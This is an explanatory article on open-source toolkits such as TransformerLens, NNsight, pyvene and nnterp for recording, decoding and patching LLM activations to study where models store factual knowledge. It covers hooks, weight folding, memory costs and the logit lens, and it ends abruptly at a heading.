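# Open-source toolkits for analysing how large language models store and use knowledge

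## What these toolkits examine and what they are made of

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Large ones can answer many factual questions without looking anything up, so the answers must come from their weights, the numbers set during training. Open-source toolkits for analysing this knowledge let a researcher record the numbers a model computes on the way to an answer (its activations), translate them into words, and alter the activations or the weights to see whether the answer changes. Researchers usually want to find out where a model stores a fact and how it retrieves it. Some also hope to correct a wrong fact without retraining the model.

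Researchers mostly write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) gives the example (Space Needle, is located in, Seattle). A GPT model given the words "The Space Needle is located in the city of" reliably continues with "Seattle".

*Knowledge Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) defines a model as having mastered a fact if, when a key word is removed from a true statement of that fact, the model fills the gap with any of a set of correct answers. By this definition, the model would know where the tower stands. The test is lenient, since a lucky guess passes, and it covers only the model's behaviour, not what happens inside it.

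### From prompt to answer

The toolkits work mainly on transformers, the most common design for language models. A transformer first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Ecco* (Alammar, 2021) shows GPT-2 XL giving Shakespeare's year of birth as two tokens, "15" and "64", because the model's vocabulary has no single token for 1564. A tool meant to track the probability of an answer may therefore track only its first half.

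Each token then becomes a vector, which the model looks up in a table and which passes through a stack of layers. In the notation of Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, with the MLP term renamed $m$, the vector for token $i$ after layer $l$ is

$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + m_i^{l}$$

where $a$ is the contribution of the layer's attention heads and $m$ that of its feed-forward part, the MLP. The running sum is the residual stream. Because each part of a layer only adds to it, a tool can take the vector before and after any addition and compare the two.

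Attention heads move information between positions. A head computes a query vector for the current position and a key vector for this and every earlier position. It scores each pair by their dot product divided by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of entries in the key vector, and turns the scores into weights that sum to one. Its output is the weighted sum of a third set of vectors, the values. Because the head doesn't use later positions, the model's computation at the token "Needle" depends only on "The Space Needle", not on the later words that ask about a city. Information about the tower computed there can affect the prediction only if attention carries it forward to the final "of", because the model makes its prediction from the vector at the last position.

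The unembedding matrix turns the final vector into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities, and "Seattle" gets the highest one.

### The MLP as a store of keys and values

The MLPs hold about two-thirds of a typical transformer's parameters: $8d^2$ per layer against $4d^2$ for attention, where $d$ is the length of the residual vector. Unlike attention, an MLP treats each position on its own. Leaving out bias terms and normalisation, it computes

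$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\, f(W_{\text{up}}\, x)$$

The first matrix expands the vector, typically to four times its length. The function $f$ then zeroes or shrinks some entries, and the second matrix returns the result to the original length. Each entry in the expanded vector is a neuron. Two research groups have described this formula as a memory with keys and values (unrelated to those in attention), but they mean different things by it.

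Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, go neuron by neuron. Write $k_i$ for the $i$-th row of $W_{\text{up}}$ and $v_i$ for the $i$-th column of $W_{\text{down}}$, and the formula becomes

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i f(k_i \cdot x)\, v_i$$

On this reading, $k_i$ detects a pattern, and $v_i$ is what the neuron adds to the residual stream when that pattern appears. The group tested the idea on a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons per layer. They sampled 160 neurons, retrieved the 25 pieces of training text that activated each one most strongly, and had graduate students look for patterns in them. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron. For example, a neuron in layer 1 responds to text that ends in "substitutes", and one in layer 16 responds to text about television shows. Lower layers mostly detect wording and upper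 layers mostly detect topics, though only one student judged each neuron.

The evidence on values is weaker. Geva and colleagues multiplied each $v_i$ by the matrix that produces the model's output scores, took the top token, and checked whether it matched the word that followed the training example that most strongly activated the neuron. In layers 1 to 10 it almost never did. From layer 11 the match rate rises to 3.5%, which is far above chance (0.0004%) but still leaves the great majority of neurons without a match. The test is strict, since it requires the exact word from a single example. A second result seems more relevant to locating facts. A typical input activates hundreds of neurons per layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top token was not the top token of any one neuron in it. The output is usually a blend of many neurons' values, so one should not expect to find a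 single neuron that stores "Seattle".

Meng and colleagues treat the layer as a whole. Their key is the entire vector of neuron activations, $k = f(W_{\text{up}}x)$, and $W_{\text{down}}$ is the memory that maps it to a value. If the columns of a matrix $K$ are many such keys and $V$ holds the matching values, training has in effect found a $W_{\text{down}}$ for which $W_{\text{down}}K \approx V$. The key for the Space Needle is the pattern of activity at the token "Needle", averaged over several different lead-in texts, and the value is a vector that encodes properties of the tower. Any pattern of activity can serve as a key, so there is no fixed list of entries. Because the entries share one matrix, writing a new one risks disturbing the others.

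Both readings describe the same multiplication. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, note that they coincide when the neurons are sparse. If only one neuron fires, for example, the pattern of activity is just that neuron. For a particular fact in an ordinary model, the 68% figure suggests that the layer-level reading is the safer default. The neuron-level reading is much easier to browse, though, and still appears in research such as *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). A sparse autoencoder is a separately trained network that splits activations into more readable parts.

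### Three meanings of "where"

"Where is the knowledge?" combines at least three questions. The first is at which layer the answer becomes decodable, meaning that some procedure can recover "Seattle" from the activations. The second is which parts of the model change the answer when disturbed. The third is which weights someone would have to rewrite to make the model say "Paris" instead.

Different methods can point to different layers for the same fact. Benz and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL the prompt "The Space Needle is located in downtown". When they applied the unembedding to intermediate layers, "Seattle" was already among the ten highest-scoring tokens at layer 3. Causal tracing, which damages the subject of the prompt and then restores one internal state at a time, pointed to layer 18. With the wording "You can find the Space Needle in downtown", the layers were 2 and 14, respectively.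 When they moved "downtown" away from the end of the prompt, the early "Seattle" disappeared, but causal tracing still pointed to layer 14. They attribute the early "Seattle" to a layer that associates "downtown" with "Seattle". If they are right, the word decoded at layer 3 is correct but unrelated to the Space Needle. These results come from a handful of prompts on one model, and Benz and colleagues say the variation needs deeper study.

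On the third question, they cite Hase and colleagues (2023), who showed that the layer where an edit works best is largely unrelated to the layer that causal tracing identifies. So a good answer to the second question may be little help in answering the third.

Knowledge may also lie partly in the connections between a model's components. Wang and colleagues consider this possibility alongside the hypothesis that knowledge sits in particular regions, such as MLPs or attention heads. If the connections carry the knowledge, a list of important layers would miss them.

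The same survey divides the methods into observation and intervention, which correspond fairly well to the three questions. Observation interprets the model's internal states without changing the computation, for example by applying the unembedding to a middle layer or training a small classifier (a probe) on the activations. Intervention changes something and measures the effect on the output. Causal tracing is one form of activation patching, an intervention that copies an activation from one run of the model into another. Observation can show that information is present, but not that the model uses it. Intervention can provide evidence of use, but it may push the model into states it might not reach by itself. For causal tracing, Meng and colleagues add random noise to the subject's embeddings, at three times the embeddings' usual spread.

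Wang and colleagues also propose that a component represents a fact if an analysis method can recover the answer from it. This rule seems too loose, because it implies that layer 3 represents the location of the Space Needle in the "downtown" prompt, which Benz and colleagues doubt.

Changing activations also differs from changing weights. In *LM-Debugger*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) describe a tool that lets users switch individual MLP neurons on or off during a run. They stress that this does not change the information in the model, only how strongly it shows in the predictions. Answering the third question requires an intervention on the weights.

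### Kinds of software and a short history

Under the word "toolkit" one finds several rather different things, and some projects fit more than one description.

- **Model-access libraries** give a programmer the activations and a means of changing them. TransformerLens, which the researcher Neel Nanda created, is the standard example: its users can save, remove or replace activations while the model runs, usually through hooks (small functions that they attach at chosen points).
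- **Single-method tools** implement one technique, often as the code that accompanies a paper. Meng and colleagues released theirs with a demonstration notebook.
- **Visual interfaces** replace programming with a screen of tables and buttons, as in LM-Debugger.
- **Workflow frameworks** gather many methods behind one set of commands. EasyEdit does this for methods that rewrite facts, and Liu, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Know-MRI*, do it for methods of interpretation.
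- **Hosted services** run on somebody else's computers and need only a browser. One is Neuronpedia, whose recent updates mention collaborations with Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

*The Language Interpretability Tool* (Tenney, Wexler and colleagues, 2020) presented LIT, a browser interface from Google and the earliest of the well-known tools. LIT is mainly used to study a model's behaviour, such as which examples it handles badly and how its output changes when a word is changed. In one of the paper's case studies, a system had to work out whom a pronoun referred to in sentences about male-dominated occupations. When the correct answer was the person in that occupation, the system was right 83% of the time with male pronouns and 37.5% of the time with female ones. This finding about the model's associations did not require examining its internals. LIT also displays attention patterns and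 embeddings, but these are secondary features.

Ecco followed in 2021 as a library for notebooks, documents that combine code and results. It wraps Hugging Face models and shows how the ranking of candidate tokens changes from layer to layer, along with the activity of neurons in the MLPs. Its developer, Alammar, recommended using the visualizations to build intuition and then forming hypotheses that can be tested.

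In 2022, toolkits began to support intervention. LM-Debugger, released in April, is based on a neuron-level interpretation of the MLP. The repository for Nanda's library, first named EasyTransformer, dates from August of that year. The library's stated goal goes beyond inspection to reverse engineering, from a model's weights, the algorithms the model learned in training. Because a large model can have hundreds of thousands of neurons, the *LM Transparency Tool* (2024) displays only the heads and neurons that mattered for a given prediction.

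The systems of 2025 and 2026 mostly combine or repair earlier tools. Know-MRI appeared in June 2025. KnowledgeDebugger combines LM-Debugger's interface with EasyEdit's methods, so that a user can rewrite a fact and see the effect layer by layer. TransformerLens reached version 3.0 in 2026 with a new primary maintainer and a different design. Earlier versions contained their own implementation of every model they supported, and any divergence from the Hugging Face original was a latent source of bugs, according to the migration guide.

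### Open weights and open source

Almost everything above requires the model's weights. Recording an activation requires running the layers, decoding it requires the unembedding matrix, and editing a fact requires permission to overwrite parameters. A company that sells access to a model over the internet typically returns only text, perhaps with a few token probabilities, so these methods can't be used. LIT is a partial exception. It can connect to a model on a remote server because much of its analysis uses only inputs and outputs. Tenney and colleagues acknowledge that LIT lacks deep integration with the model, so techniques that manipulate the model's parts directly take extra code. A hosted service lets people use these methods without having the weights themselves, but its operator still needs them.

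This restricts what outsiders can study. Benz and colleagues used GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters, for all three main case studies they published in 2026. They chose it because it runs on most hardware and other researchers still use it. They also added one example on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Outsiders cannot check how far findings on such models carry over to the much larger ones that companies keep closed.

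"Open source" refers to the licence on a tool's code. LIT has the Apache 2.0 licence and TransformerLens the MIT licence, and both let anyone use, change and redistribute the code, including commercially. Anyone can read source-available code, but its licence withholds some of those rights, often commercial use. A public repository with no licence is also source-available, since copyright reserves the rights by default. The difference may hardly matter for a one-off experiment, but it matters a good deal to a team that wants to take over an abandoned tool or build a product on it. Model weights are licensed separately, so an open-source tool can load a model whose terms are much stricter than its own.

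## Getting access to a model's internal activations

In normal use, a language model returns its logits and discards its intermediate results. A researcher who wants the vector at "Needle" after some middle layer has to save it while the model runs. Most open models run on PyTorch, a programming library for neural networks, and use code from Transformers, a library maintained by the company Hugging Face. PyTorch lets users attach hooks to a model, and the toolkits below all rely on these hooks. They differ in how much work they save the user and in whether they attach the hooks to Hugging Face's model or to their own copy of it.

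### How a hook works

A PyTorch model is a tree of modules. The whole model is a module that contains a module for each layer, and each layer contains modules for attention and the MLP, down to single weight matrices. Every module has a forward function that turns inputs into an output.

Suppose a researcher registers a forward hook on layer 5. PyTorch runs the layer, then calls the researcher's function with the module, its inputs and its output. If the function copies the output into a variable, it has recorded the activation. If it returns a different value, PyTorch passes that value to layer 6 instead, and all later computation uses the replacement. A pre-hook runs just before the forward function and can change the inputs in the same way.

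Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, give a small example with Llama 3.1 8B and the prompt "The truth is the". They put a pre-hook on layer 16's $W_{\text{down}}$, whose input is the vector of neuron activations. The hook sets three of those neurons to 10 at the last position, and the model's answer changes to its opposite, for example "lie" instead of "truth". The last step is to remove the hook, which would otherwise alter every later run.

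Plain hooks have two weaknesses. They work only at the boundaries of modules, so they can miss some useful values computed inside one. For example, a model usually computes its attention weights partway through the attention module's forward function, so a hook on that module may capture only the final output. A hook also fires every time its module runs, which during text generation means at least once per new token. A recurrent network reuses the same module at every time step, so an intervention meant for step 6 would apply to every step.

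### TransformerLens before and after version 3

HookedTransformer, the class behind the reimplemented models in earlier versions of TransformerLens, avoided the boundary problem by adding small modules at the points of interest, such as the queries, the attention weights and the neuron activations. These modules return their input unchanged and exist only so that hooks can attach to them. They have the same names in every model, so an analysis written for GPT-2 also runs on Llama.

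One drawback was that somebody had to fit each new architecture into this single implementation. Version 2.0 supported roughly two dozen model families, and requests for more kept growing, according to the TransformerLens release announcement of April 2026. Dumas (2025), in *nnterp*, points to a second drawback, numerical mismatch with the original models. Researchers studying a small effect may therefore not know whether it comes from the original model or the reimplementation.

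Version 3 loads the Hugging Face model itself and wraps it in a class named TransformerBridge. Each architecture has an adapter that maps the model's components to common names. For example, GPT-2 keeps its layers under `transformer.h` and Llama under `model.layers`, but both become `blocks` in the mappings given in TransformerLens' *Architecture Adapter Specification*. Adapters also handle structural differences. GPT-2 computes queries, keys and values with one joint matrix, while Llama uses three separate ones, so the GPT-2 adapter needs a special component for the joint matrix. Each adapter also specifies the model's type of normalisation and how to reshape its weights.

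The bridge supported 48 architectures at launch. The current TransformerLens documentation lists more than 50 architecture families and more than 9,000 models, so many of the models must share a design. A verification suite compares each adapter's outputs with those of the underlying Hugging Face model. The main gap is Mamba, a type of model that largely replaces attention with a running state. Support for Mamba is experimental, and 81 separate tests cover it instead of the standard benchmark.

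One drawback of upgrading is that the new loading function lacks four of the old options, including `n_devices`, which spread a model over several GPUs. At launch the maintainers were still working out a replacement, which is awkward for anyone with a large model. Staying on HookedTransformer is only a temporary solution because, according to TransformerLens' *Model Tables*, the next major version will remove it.

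### Why folded weights give different numbers

HookedTransformer also changed the weights as it loaded them. TransformerBridge leaves them unchanged unless the user calls `enable_compatibility_mode()`. The same model and prompt can therefore give different activations in versions 2 and 3, even though the predictions are the same.

Before attention or the MLP reads the residual stream, the layer normalises it. In GPT-2 this step is LayerNorm. For a vector $x$ whose entries have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ (leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero), it computes

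$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \gamma \odot \hat{x} + \beta, \qquad \hat{x} = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are trained vectors and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The next operation is a multiplication by a weight matrix $W$ plus a bias $b$, so one can regroup the terms:

$$W(\gamma \odot \hat{x} + \beta) + b = \big(W\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\big)\,\hat{x} + \big(W\beta + b\big)$$

Folding stores the first bracket as the new matrix and the second as the new bias, and drops $\gamma$ and $\beta$. The result on the left is unchanged apart from rounding, but a hook on the normalised vector now records $\hat{x}$ instead of $\gamma \odot \hat{x} + \beta$.

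Centring uses the fact that LayerNorm subtracts the mean. If one adds the same number to every entry of the residual vector, nothing downstream can notice. TransformerLens therefore adjusts every matrix that writes to the stream so that what it writes has mean zero. A residual vector of (3, 1, 2) becomes (1, −1, 0), and LayerNorm turns both into the same $\hat{x}$. (This doesn't work for Llama, whose RMSNorm leaves the mean in.) The unembedding gets similar treatment. Centring it subtracts one common number $c$ from all the logits, and the softmax cancels it:

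$$\frac{e^{z_i - c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j - c}} = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Compatibility mode changes the logit for "Seattle" but not its probability. It also moves the bias of the value vectors out of the attention heads. This is possible because attention weights sum to one, so the bias contributes the same amount whatever the head attends to.

These changes make it easier to calculate how much each component adds to a logit, because they remove scales and constants that would complicate the sum. They also make results harder to compare. For example, if a probe was trained on raw activations, the activations from a model in compatibility mode will differ from its training data.

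The guarantee of equal predictions also covers only runs without interventions. If a researcher sets the normalised vector to zero, the next operation returns $b$ in the raw model but $W\beta + b$ in the folded model, because folding has moved part of the signal into the bias. Two researchers could therefore run what looks like the same ablation and get different results. It seems sensible to report which weights an experiment used, and to switch compatibility mode on when reproducing work from before version 3.

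### NNsight and remote execution on NDIF

NNsight leaves the model as it is. The user opens a `with model.trace(...)` block and writes ordinary Python that refers to internal values as if they already existed, though nothing runs until the block ends.

In the design that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe, NNsight collects the operations in the block into an intervention graph. The graph has connections that read values out of the model (getters) and connections that write values back in (setters). When the block ends, NNsight attaches hooks to the modules the user mentioned and starts the model. Each time the model reaches one of those modules, the hook runs the matching part of the graph. NNsight deletes values once no later step needs them, unless the user has marked them with `.save()`. It then removes the hooks.

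The latest release, NNsight 0.8.4 of November 2026, keeps the same style. According to its documentation, the code in the block runs interleaved with the model, and `.output` returns the real tensor (an array of numbers) once the model reaches that point. The user therefore has to write the steps in the order the model computes them, with layer 3 before layer 5.

The code below records layer 18 of GPT-2 XL for the Space Needle prompt, first in TransformerLens 3 and then in NNsight.

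```python
prompt = "The Space Needle is located in the city of"

# TransformerLens 3
from transformer_lens.model_bridge import TransformerBridge
bridge = TransformerBridge.boot_transformers("openai-community/gpt2-xl")
logits, cache = bridge.run_with_cache(prompt)
layer_18 = cache["blocks.18.hook_out"]

# NNsight 0.8
from nnsight import TransformersModel
model = TransformersModel("openai-community/gpt2-xl", dispatch=True)
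with model.trace(prompt):
    layer_18 = model.transformer.h[18].output.save()
```

Both libraries count layers from zero, so this is the nineteenth layer. The TransformerLens version records every available activation and then picks one, while the NNsight version saves only the one requested. NNsight uses Hugging Face's layer names, so the last line would need `model.model.layers[18]` for a Llama model. The number of positions may also differ. GPT-2 splits the prompt into 10 tokens ("Needle" becomes "Need" and "le"), so the NNsight tensor has 10 positions with 1,600 numbers each. HookedTransformer added a beginning-of-text token to the start of the prompt by default, and the migration guide lists tokenisation as unchanged, so the TransformerLens tensor should have 11 positions. Position 3 would then be "le" in the NNsight tensor and "Need" in the TransformerLens tensor. Printing the shapes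 of both tensors is a quick way to check for this mismatch.

An intervention graph is data, so NNsight can also save it as a file and send it to another computer. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a service that keeps large open models loaded on a shared cluster and runs the experiments people send it. A user with an access key adds `remote=True` to the trace and gets back only the saved values. The available models have included Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights take up about 810 GB at two bytes per parameter.

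Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built the service because interpretability research had not kept up with the size and capability of newer models. They examined 184 papers and found that 60.6% of those published since February 2023 still studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which random guessing scores 25%. The median publicly released model was 2.7 times as large as the median model in these papers in 2019 and 2020, and 10.3 times as large by 2024.

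### Speed and memory

The same group timed how long each of four libraries took to load a model and to patch activations for a batch of 32 prompts on a machine with four H100 GPUs. The fourth library, baukit, is a small set of hook utilities. Times are in seconds.

| Library | Load GPT-2 XL | Load Llama 3.1 8B | Patch GPT-2 XL | Patch Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| baukit | 3.1 | 4.5 | 0.073 | 0.352 |
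| pyvene | 3.1 | 5.7 | 0.074 | 0.348 |
| TransformerLens | 9.0 | 20.6 | 0.205 | 0.332 |
| NNsight | 3.5 | 6.0 | 0.073 | 0.335 |

TransformerLens takes about three times as long to load a model, which the group attributes to converting the weights. They call the libraries otherwise comparable, though TransformerLens also took nearly three times as long to patch GPT-2 XL, a difference that disappears on the larger model. These figures are for HookedTransformer, and TransformerBridge may load faster because it skips the conversion by default. For most experiments on a local machine, speed doesn't look like a good reason to choose one library over another.

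Running OPT models remotely on NDIF was faster than loading and running them locally from about 3 billion parameters upwards. Across models from 125 million to 66 billion parameters, local loading time grew almost in proportion to size, whereas NDIF already had the models loaded and added a roughly constant communication delay. Users of the public service may also have to queue, since several people share each copy of a model and, in the 2024 design, their requests run one after another.

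Dumas writes that NNsight uses less memory than TransformerLens, citing Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, but their four-library comparison measures only time. The claim is plausible because NNsight discards values it no longer needs, while TransformerLens's `run_with_cache` keeps them all by default. The difference should be much smaller for a TransformerLens user who records a single activation through a hook.

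All these libraries normally run models through Hugging Face's code, which is slow. *vLLM Lens*, a write-up of a competing tool, reports that this code runs at about a tenth of the speed of vLLM, a program for serving language models quickly. The tool's developers have an interest in the comparison, but the gap matters for anyone who wants activations from many thousands of generated texts. NNsight now also includes a wrapper for vLLM.

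### pyvene: interventions as configuration

Whereas NNsight expresses an intervention as code, *pyvene* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) has the user describe it in a small dictionary. The dictionary names a layer, a component such as the MLP output, and a type of intervention, such as replacing a value, adding to it or just collecting it. pyvene wraps the model accordingly, with getter hooks that save activations and setter hooks that overwrite them. The user supplies the prompts and token positions at run time. Each hook also tracks the time step, so it can act at step 6 of a recurrent network and leave the other steps alone.

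A pyvene description of an intervention is easy to save and share, and users can upload an altered model to Hugging Face's public site for others to load. pyvene is also convenient for interventions that involve several prompts. In one example, the main prompt is "The capital of Spain is". pyvene takes the activation at "language" from "The language of Spain is" and the one at "Italy" from "The capital of Italy is", and inserts both into the main run at layer 3. "Italian" then appears among the top five predictions. Wu and colleagues also used pyvene to reproduce the causal tracing of the Space Needle fact in about 20 lines of code.

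pyvene can both collect and replace activations, so researchers can use it to compare the two methods directly. Wu and colleagues looked for the gender of a name in Pythia-6.9B, using sentences such as "Sarah walked because she". A linear probe predicted the pronoun perfectly from almost every layer and position, but an intervention trained to swap the gender worked at far fewer of them. At most of the places where the probe found gender information, the model apparently did not use it to choose the pronoun.

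The pyvene paper acknowledges that supporting complex intervention schemes reduces computational efficiency. The timings above show no slowdown for simple patching, so this probably matters mainly for nested interventions or very large models. A configuration is also less flexible than code when an experiment needs a calculation that pyvene doesn't provide, although users can write their own intervention types.

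### nnterp: common names and load-time checks

nnterp is a thin layer on top of NNsight that removes the differences in naming. It presents every supported model as a set of `layers`, each with a `self_attn` and an `mlp`, followed by a final normalisation and the unembedding. `model.layers_output[5]` returns the residual vectors after layer 5 (counting from zero) whether the model is GPT-2, Llama or Gemma. This is close to what TransformerBridge offers, and both leave the computation to Hugging Face's code. TransformerBridge reaches further inside the layers. Access to queries, keys and values is still on the wish list in the documentation of nnterp 1.3.0, and Dumas lists the activations inside the MLP as future work. Anyone who wants to look at individual neurons has to drop down to NNsight, which nnterp allows at any point.

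Its most distinctive feature is a set of tests that run each time a model loads. They check that

- module outputs have the expected shapes;
- attention weights sum to one, if the user has asked for them;
- an intervention changes the model's output;
- skipping layers preserves causality.

The third test is important because an intervention that silently does nothing looks exactly like evidence that a layer doesn't matter. Dumas describes the tests as sanity checks and says that subtle bugs may get past them. According to the current nnterp documentation, the renaming check is on by default, but users can turn it off.

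It is unclear how many models nnterp covers. Dumas gives 16 architecture families in one place and 21 in another, while his appendix lists 26 tested model classes. A family can include several classes (Gemma has four), so the class count is not comparable with the family counts. The package page for version 1.3.0 gives no number. The list of 26 classes is the most useful guide because readers can check it for a particular model. Access to attention weights was unfinished at the time for four of these classes, including the one for OpenAI's gpt-oss models.

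### When the output changes shape

All the tools that wrap Hugging Face models change when Hugging Face changes its code, a weakness that HookedTransformer mostly avoided.

Before version 4.54 of Transformers, a Llama layer returned a tuple, a group of values with the residual vectors first, and researchers wrote `output[0]` to get those vectors. From version 4.54, Llama and Qwen layers return the tensor directly. Hugging Face's *release notes* (2025) date that version to 25 July and mark it as containing breaking changes. Dumas reports that the new format caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments, and that nnterp's tests caught the change on the first day.

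The bugs stayed silent because `output[0][:, -1]` is legal in both formats, so Python raises no error. The tensor has three dimensions: prompt, position and vector entry. In the old format, the expression selected the whole vector at the last position of every prompt. In the new one, `output[0]` selects the first prompt, and `[:, -1]` then selects the last entry of the vector at every position. If a researcher sets this slice to zero to test the layer, the old format erases the entire vector at the last position, while the new one erases only one number out of several thousand at each position of the first prompt. In the new format, the prediction will probably hardly change, and the researcher may conclude that the layer is unimportant.

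Other indexing patterns raise an error with the new format. The patching example in Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues' paper would do so because it uses three indices after `output[0]`.

The problem is likely to recur. Hugging Face's *Transformers v5 release notes* describe the library's first major release in five years, with reworked internals, and Releasebot's *transformers Updates & Release Notes* (2026) show that it had reached version 5.22 by the end of October 2026. NNsight's documentation now notes that a GPT-2 layer returns a plain tensor while its attention module still returns a tuple. A project that needs reproducible results should pin the versions of both Transformers and the toolkit, and check the shape of each activation before using it.

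### Attention weights and padding

Attention weights are also hard to get because fast implementations such as Flash Attention compute the result of attention block by block and never hold the full table of weights in memory. The older "eager" implementation is slower but calculates the whole table. In nnterp, users select it with `enable_attention_probs=True`. nnterp then reads the weights from a variable inside Hugging Face's attention function, so a new Hugging Face release can break the feature by renaming that variable.

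When prompts of different lengths go through the model together, the tokenizer adds padding tokens to the shorter ones so that they all fit in one tensor. If the padding is on the right, the last position of a short prompt is a padding token, and the prediction there is meaningless. If the padding is on the left, the last position holds the prompt's final token, but every token in the short prompt moves to a higher index. In a model with learned position embeddings, such as GPT-2, left padding can also change the activations unless the software corrects the position numbers.

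Indexing mistakes are easy to make when patching activations. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues' example uses two left-padded prompts, "The Colosseum is located in the city of" and "The Louvre is located in the city of". It copies the vector at index 5 in the first prompt to index 6 in the second and describes both as the last token of the subject. But the prompts end with the same words, so left padding must put the last subject token at the same index in both, and at least one of the indices is wrong. The paper reports that the patch still changes the answer from "Paris" to "Rome", so a successful result doesn't prove that the intervention hit the intended token. Users can check this by printing the token at each index before patching. In current versions of NNsight, they can also give each prompt its own block, which accesses only that prompt's rows.

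### How much memory a full recording needs

To store the residual stream after every layer, one needs

$$\text{bytes} = L \times T \times d \times s$$

for $L$ layers, $T$ tokens, vectors of length $d$ and $s$ bytes per number. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers and vectors of length 1,600. At four bytes per number, the 10 tokens of the Space Needle prompt take $48 \times 10 \times 1{,}600 \times 4$ bytes, or about 3 MB. A prompt of 1,024 tokens, the longest the model accepts, takes 315 MB. A batch of 32 such prompts takes 10 GB, more than the model's own weights (about 6 GB).

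Attention weights grow faster, because every token has a weight for every other. GPT-2 XL has 25 heads per layer, so a full set for one 1,024-token prompt needs $48 \times 25 \times 1{,}024^2 \times 4$ bytes, or 5 GB, which is 16 times as much as the residual stream. The 10-token prompt needs under half a megabyte. An experiment can therefore run on short factual prompts and then crash on a long document, especially if it records everything by default.

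The simplest way to reduce memory use is to save fewer activations. Many experiments on facts need only those at the last subject token and the final token. Saving these two positions across all 48 layers of GPT-2 XL takes about 0.6 MB, regardless of prompt length. Moving saved activations from the GPU to ordinary memory also helps. So does turning off gradient tracking, because otherwise PyTorch may keep many more intermediate values in memory for each one saved.

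With a remote model, the network connection can become the bottleneck. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers and vectors of length 16,384, so recording one vector per layer for each of 1,024 tokens, at two bytes per number, produces 4.2 GB of data. At 60 MB per second, the network speed in one of Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues' tests, the download would take about 70 seconds. Doing the calculation on the server greatly reduces the amount of data to transfer. For example, a trace that measures how far a patch shifts the model from "Paris" to "Rome" can compute the difference between the two logits on the server and send back a single number.

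## Reading what a layer or neuron encodes

A recorded activation is a list of numbers. To interpret it, most toolkits apply the model's unembedding to vectors from earlier layers or to the weights of single neurons, although training fitted the unembedding to the final residual vector. This produces ranked lists of tokens, which are quick to read but easy to over-interpret.

### The logit lens

The logit lens, which dates from 2020, treats the residual vector after layer $l$ as if it were the last one. It applies the model's final normalisation, then the unembedding matrix $W_U$:

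$$p^{l} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h^{l})\big)$$

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) point out in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that this amounts to setting to zero everything that the later layers would have added.

Suppose a tiny model has residual vectors with two entries and a vocabulary of three words, "Seattle", "Paris" and "the". Their rows in $W_U$ are (2, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2). At the last position, the vector after a middle layer is (1, 7), and the remaining layers add (6, −6) to it. The model uses RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the square root of the mean of its squared entries. For (1, 7) this is $\sqrt{(1+49)/2} = 5$, so the normalised vector is (0.2, 1.4). Its dot products with the three rows are 0.4, 0.2 and 2.8, which the softmax turns into probabilities.

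| Layer | Residual vector | Normalised | "Seattle" | "Paris" | "the" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | (1, 7) | (0.2, 1.4) | 8% | 6% | 86% |
| Final | (7, 1) | (1.4, 0.2) | 75% | 18% | 7% |

Without the normalisation, "the" would get more than 99.99% at the middle layer. Dividing by a single number never changes the ranking of the tokens, but the other steps of LayerNorm can. The formulas published for LM-Debugger and KnowledgeDebugger leave normalisation out, so anyone comparing top-ten lists from two tools should check how each tool's code handles it.

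With NNsight, and the model and prompt from the earlier example, the lens takes four lines:

```python
with model.trace(prompt):
    h = model.transformer.h[18].output
    logits = model.lm_head(model.transformer.ln_f(h))
    top_ten = logits[0, -1].topk(10).indices.save()
```

In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 8B the German numbers from one to seven. The middle layers decoded mostly to English tokens, and the correct German tokens appeared only in later layers. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) lists other findings from decoding intermediate layers, for example that misleading examples in a prompt make the prediction wrong only after a critical layer.

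### Why early layers decode poorly

In the toy model, the logit lens decodes the middle layer to "the". The model may not have computed the city yet. Alternatively, the later layers might add a constant (6, −6) on every prompt, which the unembedding relies on. Or the middle layer might store "Seattle" along the second axis, and later layers might move it to the first. In the last two cases, the middle layer's vector already determines the city, but the logit lens doesn't show it.

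Belrose and colleagues found that the second kind of problem is common. In Pythia 12B, the way the entries of the residual vector vary together changes steadily from layer to layer, and often sharply at the end. A few entries with very large variance also appear partway through the model. The unembedding is trained to decode vectors from the final layer, so it can decode earlier ones incorrectly.

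They also measured the lens's bias by comparing its average probability for each token, over a large sample of text, with the model's own. For GPT-Neo-2.7B the two differed by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and the much larger Pythia 12B differ by 0.0068 bits. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top token was often just the input token. A researcher who doesn't see "Seattle" in the lens's output before layer 20 therefore can't conclude that the model hasn't retrieved it by then.

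### The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens

The tuned lens adds a correction for each layer before decoding:

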